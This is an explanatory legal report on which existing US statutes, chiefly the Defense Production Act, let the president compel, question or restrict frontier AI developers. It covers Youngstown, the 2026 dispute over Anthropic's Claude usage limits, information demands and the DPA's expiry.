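# Existing US legal powers over frontier AI companies

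## What the president can and cannot do to a company without a new law

Congress has passed no statute that licenses or supervises frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The president and federal agencies still have considerable power over these companies through older statutes that Congress wrote to govern wartime production, technology exports, foreign sanctions, patents and government purchasing. Depending on the law, officials can order a company to supply a product, demand information from it, stop it from serving certain foreign customers or bar it from federal contracts. They cannot give themselves such a power if no law provides it. The main earlier survey of these powers is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI),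 a legal research organization.

### From statute to order

The US president has no general authority to give orders to private companies. Congress often delegates power to the president through a statute that sets a purpose, a condition and a range of permitted measures, and lets the president decide when to use them. The president then usually delegates that power to a department. For example, the Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Executive Order 13603 gives six agencies the president's DPA power to demand priority supply, and Commerce Department regulations set out how those agencies and the companies must handle such a demand.

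A demand on a company may start as an executive order, a rule or a letter, which differ in how quickly they work and how long they last. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to have the Commerce Department collect reports from AI developers. The reports were to cover how developers trained and secured their models, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it) and how the models did in adversarial safety tests. The order instructed the department, which then had to seek the reports from the companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 without needing a vote in Congress.

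Chip exports show the other two. On August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs a license for specified exports. As LawAI recounts, the letter covered certain chips bound for China and Russia and took effect at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a rule. A general rule on AI chips followed six weeks later. In response, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit under the new limits and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, the department extended the controls to those chips and waived the usual 30-day wait before the change took effect.

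A company that dislikes an order can obey it, sue, or redesign its product to avoid it, though a redesign works only until the agency notices. If the company sues, it can argue that the agency misread the statute, that it skipped a required procedure, or that the order violates the Constitution. It can also argue that the president had no power to act. The leading case on that point is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authorization from Congress.

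### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers of America failed to agree on a new contract. After the union gave notice of a strike, President Truman referred the dispute to the Federal Wage Stabilization Board, but its report did not produce a settlement. On April 4, 1952, the union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman believed a stoppage would immediately endanger national defense because nearly all weapons contained steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the nation's steel mills and keep them running.

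The seizure left the companies' day-to-day management largely unchanged. Truman's order kept the existing managements in place, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies could also keep paying dividends unless Sawyer directed otherwise. But Sawyer now had final authority, and he could set the terms of employment, which the strike was about. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

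The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In court, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge argued that the seizure rested on the president's inherent executive powers rather than any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judge Pine of the District Court rejected the claim and on April 30 ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. The Court of Appeals suspended that order the same day, so the government kept the mills during the appeal. The Supreme Court heard argument on May 12 and 13 and ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

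The companies won in the US Supreme Court by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) starts from the premise that a president's power to issue an order must come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Black found no act of Congress that authorized the order. Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the DPA, whose seizure procedure the government described as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis". Black also gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor relations, to reject an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures.

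The only other possible source of authority was the Constitution. Black held that the president's role as commander in chief does not extend to taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He also held that the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorize the seizure, writing that it "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker". Congress could have authorized the same seizure, but Truman could not order it alone, even if earlier presidents had done similar things.

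The opinion also matters to a company that wants a court to block an order it thinks unlawful. The government had argued that the courts need not stop the seizure, because the firms could claim compensation afterwards. Black doubted that they could recover money for an unlawful taking, and he thought the damage to a going business would be hard or impossible to measure, so the Court decided at once whether the seizure was lawful. An AI developer ordered to hand over its model weights could argue at least as strongly that later compensation would be inadequate, since it has no reliable way to get a copied file back.

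### Jackson's three categories

Black drew a hard line: either Congress or the Constitution had given the power, or it did not exist. Justice Robert Jackson joined the opinion but wrote his own as well, and Jackson's became the most influential of the five concurrences, as Milestone Documents notes. He had advised a president himself, as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he thought that the extent of presidential power varies with what Congress has done. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts into three categories:

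1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. Courts presume that the act is valid, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have some authority. Jackson expected the outcome here to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory.
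3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power over the matter that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on when and how the government could seize property, and Truman had bypassed them.

Officials who act against an AI developer nearly always cite a statute, and so claim the first category. If the statute does not cover the measure, the president falls into the second or third category, so the lawsuit becomes a dispute over what an old statute covers. Critics of Executive Order 14110, for example, said that the DPA concerns production, not restriction, and so could not support reporting duties for AI developers. LawAI found that objection legally dubious, but conceded that the government had mostly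 used the provision for one-time industry surveys and never for indefinite, ongoing reporting. The major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for action of vast economic or political significance, makes courts less willing to read old statutes broadly. Even an act in the first category can violate the First Amendment or another constitutional right.

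Suppose a president ordered a developer to halt a training run without citing a statute. Congress has never passed a law on that subject, so the government would argue that the order falls in the second category and point to the emergency. The developer's lawyers would look for a bill or amendment that Congress had considered and voted down, as it did with seizures in 1947, and argue that the order falls in the third. The outcome is uncertain, but after *Youngstown* the president would not be the favorite to win.

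### Seven kinds of control

Whether a statute fits depends on the government's aim. The government might want to get a copy of a model, learn what the model can do, or keep it away from someone else. The table pairs each aim with the law that serves it best.

| What the government wants | Main legal basis | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain a model or service | DPA Title I, through rated orders, which a company must accept and fill ahead of other work | Its normal use is to speed up supply of a product, not to change or restrict one |
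| To learn about a model | DPA section 705; section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Information only; neither provision stops a release |
| To restrict who uses a model | Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on civilian and dual-use exports; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Both need a foreign element, and published software mostly falls outside the export rules |
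| To keep research secret | Invention Secrecy Act, through secrecy orders | The orders attach to inventions described in patent applications |
| To block investors | DPA section 721, through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Foreign investors only |
| To refuse to buy | Procurement law, including supply chain risk designations, which let an agency exclude a supplier | Reaches federal systems and contracts, not private customers |
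| To own or run the firm | No general statute | The DPA's seizure title has lapsed; what remains is narrow or untried |

Three of the seven powers in the table rely on the DPA, which explains why it comes up so often in arguments about AI. The law behind the last row has changed since Truman's presidency. The DPA then included a seizure procedure, which Truman found too slow, but it no longer does.

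The "foreign element" in the third row is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). AI developers employ many foreign nationals and sell to customers worldwide. Officials can also use a power in one row to get a result listed in another, because a company that fears losing its export license or federal contracts may agree to terms that no statute would let the government impose. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA on Anthropic, and in June of that year an export order covered the company's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

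No row plainly covers the case that worries many people most, an American company training a dangerous model on American soil for American customers.

### What LawAI ranked as promising

In a 2024 memorandum, LawAI asked whether existing law could support "AI Oversight", a regime under which the government tracks and licenses both AI hardware and the creation of frontier systems, and licenses the release of those systems. It concluded that a robust regime "would almost certainly require new legislation". It also ranked existing powers by how useful they might be in the meantime.

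LawAI ranked five powers as particularly promising: the DPA, the export regulations, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Lower-ranked powers included CFIUS review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, several statutes on biological and chemical weapons, and section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an emergency power over radio stations and some electronic devices that might, on a stretched reading, let a president close or seize data centers. The ranking reflects how useful each power would be and how likely it is to be used. LawAI declined to estimate how any of them would fare in court because too much would depend on the details, so a high rank does not mean that a power would survive a legal challenge.

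Each of the top five powers is limited in scope. LawAI thought that the government could in theory build a partial licensing scheme on Title I of the DPA by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, but called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that had not been used since the Cold War. The export rules and IEEPA apply only where there is a foreign element. Funding conditions bind only companies that take federal money, so a developer could avoid them by giving up federal business. LawAI was fairly optimistic that the courts would uphold such conditions, because they generally let a president attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. A contract clause could forbid a supplier to publish any sufficiently advanced model before a safety review, and could even bar it from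 dealing with companies that refuse the same terms.

Companies cannot avoid the FTC's authority in this way. Section 5 of its statute prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no countervailing benefit outweighs. The commission has used this language to build something like a federal data security code through individual lawsuits. Most of those cases ended in settlements that required the company to adopt security practices and accept outside audits, and in several the company had to delete models it had developed from illegally collected data. LawAI suggested that the FTC might approach AI safety similarly, by suing a developer that releases a model without reasonable precautions and settling for audits. But the FTC would have to go case by case, and LawAI repeated commentators'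 view that section 5 would be an "awkward tool" against risks such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally handled.

LawAI's ranking has held up only in part. LawAI expected new uses of export controls on AI in the near future, and the June 2026 order bears that out. But much of its evidence that the government was already using the DPA and IEEPA on AI came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Its list also omits two powers in the table above, secrecy orders and supply chain exclusion. The omission makes sense in a survey about licensing a whole industry, but it means LawAI considered federal purchasing mainly as a way to attach safety conditions and hardly as a way to punish a single supplier.

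### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its duties include reviewing how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommending better responses, including under existing government authorities. It must also report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the proper federal role in overseeing it.

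The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The deadline falls on about February 12, 2027, but the White House chief of staff can extend the work or move it to another agency, according to a leaked copy of the charter described in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules.

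The Force's leaders have warned AI companies that they will not tolerate late reporting of incidents, and Stan reports that Michael is to build the reporting system. Under *Youngstown*'s reasoning, a charter cannot oblige a private company to report anything. The government would need a statute, such as section 705 of the DPA, or the companies' consent. The drafters seem to have recognized this limit, because the charter also proposes to examine whether the law should require AI developers to report breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

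By early November 2026 the Force had published no report. The most concrete step came from the Justice Department, which announced its own AI task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the new task force will organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, write guidance on prosecutions and be the main contact for Clayton's group.

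## Orders to supply: Title I of the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and direct how companies distribute goods and services. The Pentagon routinely uses it to get equipment and software sooner. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA in a new way, by making Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on military use. He did not follow through, so no court has ruled on whether Title I allows this. The government can clearly use Title I to buy an existing product ahead of other customers, but it is disputed whether it can also make a company change the product or the terms of sale.

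### What the statute allows

The main provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4511, covers contracts and orders that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The DPA defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space programs, military aid to other countries, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition to subsidize favored industries. A model that the Pentagon uses in military operations easily fits the definition. A company would have a better chance of contesting an order for a model with no defense or infrastructure use, although the word "deems" leaves most of the judgment to the president.

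The priority power lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract before any other contract. To secure that priority, he can also require any company he finds capable of the work to accept the contract. The broader allocation power lets him decide how companies distribute goods, services and the use of their facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense, according to the text FindLaw publishes. Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders* shows that the priority power does not extend to employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to keep an engineer in her job at an AI developer, even though he can order work from the company.

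It is unclear whether the government can compel a company to accept orders for products it does not already sell. A company could argue that the power covers only its existing products, because Congress granted it "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and priority concerns which customer is served first. The government would rely on the word "capable", which refers to what a company could make as well as what it makes now.

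Under section 4511(b), the president may use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, treats these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statutory text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, requires them only for controlling general distribution in the civilian market. The president would therefore need the findings to ration AI chips across the country, but not normally to issue an order to one AI developer.

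Executive Order 13603 gives other agencies the president's Title I powers over resources such as food, energy and health supplies, and gives the Commerce Department those powers over everything else. AI models and computing capacity therefore fall to Commerce. Commerce lets the Pentagon place priority orders, but decides on allocation and disputed orders itself. Hegseth could have started the process against Anthropic, but would probably have needed Commerce to finish it.

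### How a rated order works

Commerce's rules for Title I are the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, 15 C.F.R. Part 700. A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order. It has a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. Most are rated DO. Orders rated DX, for the most urgent defense programs, take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over commercial orders. A company must postpone other customers' work if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a developer with a rated order for a model might have to place rated orders for the cloud capacity to run it.

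The government pays for what it orders. The supplier may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. It normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must reject a delivery date that it cannot meet and offer the earliest date that it can. It may also refuse an order on several other grounds, three of which matter for AI:

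- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item that the company does not supply or a service that it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

These protections apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department, which wrote them, can set them aside in a particular case. But a company that lost the protection of the regulation could still argue that the statute does not authorize the order.

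A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but executives will take the prospect of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignored one would be in contempt. If a company complies with an order, the DPA bars its other customers from recovering damages for delays the order caused.

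### How presidents have used Title I

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), reports that the government regularly uses priority orders in defense procurement, including for software and IT services, and that few people dispute that it can. Allocation is much rarer. The government rationed aluminum, copper and other materials during the Korean War, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein quotes, found that it had barely used the power since.

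One of the more aggressive orders came during the California energy crisis. In January 2001 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric was close to insolvency, and natural gas suppliers were refusing to sell to it because they feared it would not pay. On President Clinton's last full day in office, his administration ordered them to keep selling. The Bush administration extended the orders, then let them lapse in February. The orders overrode the suppliers' objections to the utility's credit, but they covered a product the suppliers already sold and a customer they already had. They are a helpful precedent for a government that wants to override a seller's terms, though the administration relied on a natural gas statute as well as the DPA.

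During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government came closer to requiring a company to make a new product. In March 2020, President Trump directed his health secretary to use Title I to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which GM did not normally make. But GM had already begun preparing to build them with a medical device company and did not fight the order in court. Both the Trump and Biden administrations also used the DPA to give vaccine contracts priority. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued an allocation order that restricted exports of respirators, masks and gloves, so LawAI's statement that the allocation power had gone unused since the Cold War is too strong. But the pandemic orders dealt with physical shortages, and the government did not tell a company to remove a safety feature from its product in any of these cases.

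Title III of the DPA offers companies money rather than giving them orders. The president can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production of goods essential to national defense, usually after he determines that certain conditions hold. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. Most of the prominent recent uses of the DPA have relied on Title III. The second Trump administration has invoked it for minerals and energy, and in October 2026 announced DPA funding for fuel refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that even for munitions during a war with Iran, the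 president's June 2026 memorandum relied on voluntary agreements between companies and the government. Title III might help finance a data center, but it doesn't let the government compel an unwilling developer to do anything.

### The threat to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Hegseth directed in his AI strategy memorandum that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On Tuesday, February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed for classified work too.

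Anthropic did not give way, and the administration then designated it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier instead of compelling it to supply. Hegseth had already used that label in February, and Rozenshtein found it hard to reconcile with a DPA order, which presumes that the government badly needs the product. The contradiction would embarrass the government in court but probably would not defeat an order by itself, because the president only has to deem the order "necessary or appropriate".

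President Biden's reporting demand, which rested on Title VII of the DPA, makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but it is weak evidence that the government can force a company to supply a model on terms the company rejects.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, predicted that a company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. This makes sense given the criminal penalties. But Rozenshtein suspected that the government did not need to win in court, since a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behavior. Baker had made a similar point about the DPA in general, that officials can often get what they want by consultation when a company knows they might invoke the law. In this case, however, the threat alone did not change the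 company's behavior.

### The same model without usage restrictions

The Pentagon most likely wanted the existing Claude model, with the same weights and capabilities but without the contractual limits on its use. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them.

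Under Commerce's rules, Anthropic has a ground for refusing the order whether the restrictions are part of the product, in which case it does not supply the item ordered, or only terms of sale, in which case the buyer is refusing to meet its established terms. The government could reply that usage limits are not "regularly established" if a developer negotiates different ones with different customers. Anthropic has a fairly good answer, because it has kept these two limits since it entered the defense market. A developer that had already given another customer unrestricted access would have a much weaker answer, since it could not offer the government stricter terms on a comparable order.

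The government therefore has a better case if it avoids the refusal grounds. Commerce could direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway, or use the allocation power. Government lawyers would argue that a power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks appropriate includes the power to replace the seller's conditions with his own. The 2001 gas orders offer some support, because those suppliers had also objected to the terms. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government, though he agrees with Bullock that neither side is sure to win.

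A strong objection is that "allocate" ordinarily means to divide up a limited supply. Commerce's regulations reserve allocation mainly for cases in which priority orders cannot secure enough supply, or could do so only by causing severe disruption. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon, and the dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with it, so a court could hold that there was nothing to allocate. Rozenshtein does not press this point, but it may be Anthropic's best argument against the use of the allocation power. The government would reply that Congress did not limit the power to shortages, except where the president wants to control the civilian market.

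Even if the government got every usage restriction removed from a contract, the model might still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to. The Pentagon might then ask for a different model.

### A model retrained to drop its safeguards

An order to retrain Claude would require Anthropic to make something it does not sell. The company would cite the provision that lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply. If Commerce overrode that refusal, Anthropic would argue that the DPA does not let the government compel companies to make new products. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the opposite view, that the government can force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it intended one. Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine favors the narrower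 reading.

The government could also argue from the statute's text. The DPA defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and retraining a model could count as development. The government's best precedent would be the order for GM to make ventilators, but that precedent is weak because GM was willing to make them.

Some developers also keep versions of their models that lack the usual refusals, for use in internal safety tests. The government could demand one of these and argue that it was an existing item. But a company that had never sold such a version could reject the order on the ground that the item was made only for its own use. Commerce could override that ground as well. The government's statutory case would then be stronger than in a demand for retraining, because the company would not have to create anything.

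In the closest court case, the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their jurisdiction. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused, writing that the government sought "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA, because Congress wrote it expressly to compel production, whereas the All Writs Act only fills gaps left by other statutes. The Apple case still suggests how a court might react to an order that makes a company undo its own security work.

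An order would also be hard to enforce. Retraining takes skilled staff, who could resign, and the government would struggle to prove that a company had deliberately done a mediocre job.

### Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. Under this argument, training is partly an editorial choice, because Anthropic decides which values Claude should express and publishes a long document describing them. If the government made it train Claude to assist with mass surveillance, the company would have to write new training material and produce a model that expressed values it opposes. Apple made a similar claim about computer code in 2016, but the FBI found another way into the phone in the best-known case before an appeals court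 could rule.

Supreme Court precedent offers support to both sides of a First Amendment challenge to a supply order. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, although several justices doubted how far the principle extends. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites whose message she rejected. An order to make a custom model resembles that requirement. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is more favorable to the government. It upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because the law regulated what the universities did, not what they said.

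The government would argue that a model for military use is a tool, and that nobody would mistake its output on a classified network for Anthropic's opinion. That argument is reasonable for a model that only identifies objects in drone footage, but weaker for one that discusses ethics and explains its refusals. Even if a court found that retraining was speech, the government could win by showing a compelling need and no less restrictive way to meet it. The Pentagon would find that harder to show if other developers had already accepted its terms.

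Anthropic's First Amendment claim is much weaker if the government wants only to remove usage restrictions, because the company would not have to write or train anything. It would be objecting to how a customer used a finished product. Rozenshtein therefore raises the First Amendment problem for retraining, and calls the question unsettled.

### Computing capacity for the government

The government might instead want computing capacity, which cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell. A rated order for it would therefore be an order for an existing service. Ordinary usage limits would rarely be a problem, because the government could accept the provider's standard terms. If the provider had no spare capacity, it would have to take some from commercial customers, and an AI developer could lose the chips it had reserved for a training run. The developer could not recover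 damages from the cloud company for obeying the order.

A developer that owns or leases chips for its own work, by contrast, sells access to models rather than raw computing capacity, so it could refuse a priority order for that capacity on the ground that it does not supply it. Google sells both. It would have to accept an order for the kind of capacity it sells, but it could try to protect the clusters it reserves for its own research.

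The allocation power fits better here than in the dispute over Claude's usage terms, because computing capacity is limited. Commerce's regulations provide for three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. A directive requires a company to take or stop an action, such as diverting a facility from one use to another. An allotment caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use. The DPA's definition of facilities covers buildings and the services related to their use, so the government could plausibly apply all three to data centers.

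Commerce would first have to explain why ordinary priority orders were not enough. A set-aside at one data center would probably not need the civilian-market findings in § 4511(b), but nationwide rationing of chips would. It is less clear whether rationing rented computing time would need them. Section 4511(b) requires the findings for control of any "material" but does not mention services, so the government could argue that it needs no findings to ration a cloud service. Cloud companies would reply that this lets the government avoid the limit by regulating the rental of chips instead of their sale.

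A directive could also stop a training run by diverting the data center to defense work. This is one of the few ways Title I could restrict AI development inside the United States. But if the government had no real use for the capacity, the developer would argue that national defense was a pretext for regulation that Congress had not authorized. LawAI's proposal to allocate chips only to companies that meet safety conditions would face the same objection. The government's case would be strongest in an actual military emergency when chips were scarce.

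### Expiry and renewal

Title I expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1953 Congress let four of the original seven titles expire, including the one that authorized the government to requisition property. The remaining titles lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025.

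Recent extensions of the DPA have been short. A November 2025 law revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense policy act then extended it to September 30, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records. A stopgap spending act next moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed that act 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, and the president signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

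Title I was therefore in force in early December 2026, but had only days left. Congress had not passed another funding law by December 3, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that another stopgap looked inevitable and that the White House had suggested one through March 31. A new stopgap would keep Title I in force only if it also extended the DPA. A few of the DPA's provisions do not expire, including liability protection for companies that obey orders and CFIUS review of foreign investment. If Title I did lapse, the military would still have a narrower power to place priority orders under the Selective Service Act.

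The House has approved a longer renewal of the DPA, through 2031, in its version of the next defense policy act, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, after a procedural vote failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

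A separate House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would also narrow Title I. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would let the president use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. If it had been law when Hegseth threatened Anthropic, he could not have relied on a general claim of defense need. But the restriction would be modest, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

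## Demands for information and voluntary access agreements

Officials may want to know what a model can do before they decide whether to buy it or restrict it. Section 705 of the DPA lets the government demand this information, and in 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. Since June 2026 his administration has asked developers to show it new models voluntarily, and in September six technology executives signed a White House accord on safety controls. Neither arrangement is legally binding, but the administration also controls export licenses and federal contracts, so a developer may not feel free to refuse.

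### What the government can demand

Section 705 of the DPA, 50 U.S.C. § 4555, lets the president require a company to write reports and keep records, inspect its books, premises and property, and question its staff under oath. According to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*, he may do so to enforce the DPA or to study whether industry can support national defense. Executive Order 13603 delegates this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to defense. Newsroom America's November 2026 items on the DPA include a typical example, a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the barriers to 3D printing. According to LawAI, the bureau had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

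Before making a demand, officials must define its purpose and check that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that had given its test results to one agency could therefore object if Commerce also demanded them. A company that willfully refuses a valid demand faces the same penalties as one that disobeys a rated order, and the government can ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

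The government must keep the information secret if the company asks, unless the president determines that secrecy would harm national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to FindLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. This protection matters to AI developers because a thief could use a report on how they secure their model weights.

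The power to inspect "property" might allow the government to do more than demand written reports. Government lawyers could argue that a model on a company's servers is property, and that inspecting it means running tests on it. If that argument succeeded, officials could compel access to unreleased models. A developer would respond that Congress meant factories and warehouses. No court has decided the question.

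It is also unclear whether the government could still demand information under section 705 if the DPA lapsed on December 11, 2026. The Congressional Research Service does not list the section among those exempt from expiry. But its text gives the president the power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", as printed in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The government would rely on those words to keep demanding information. A company could reply that the two years are for winding up old DPA business, such as checking compliance with past orders, and do not allow new surveys.

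### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training any model with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated figure for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where their clusters were and how powerful they were. The order defined a large cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. Such a cluster could reach the main threshold in about twelve days at full capacity.

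The order gave Commerce 90 days to put the duty into effect. LawAI found that by January 29, 2024, the department had said on social media that it had begun to require reports, but that it published no details of what it had asked. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that developers had to disclose their safety test results but did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. The government could therefore learn what a company had found but could not easily compare results across companies.

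After running a pilot survey, Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the department whether it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. Commerce would then have sent it questions about its training runs, security, model weights and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds.

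Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because the department would normally have needed another rulemaking to repeal it. Section 705 did not change, so any president could restore the reporting duty with a new order.

### Industrial surveys and safety regulation

Section 705 does not require a national emergency, although critics of the 2023 order objected that AI was not one. Their better argument was about purpose. The section allows the government to collect information to administer the DPA and to study industrial capacity, and the DPA contains no safety standard for AI models. Biden's adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". A developer's lawyers would have quoted him to argue that Commerce was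 regulating products rather than measuring the country's ability to defend itself.

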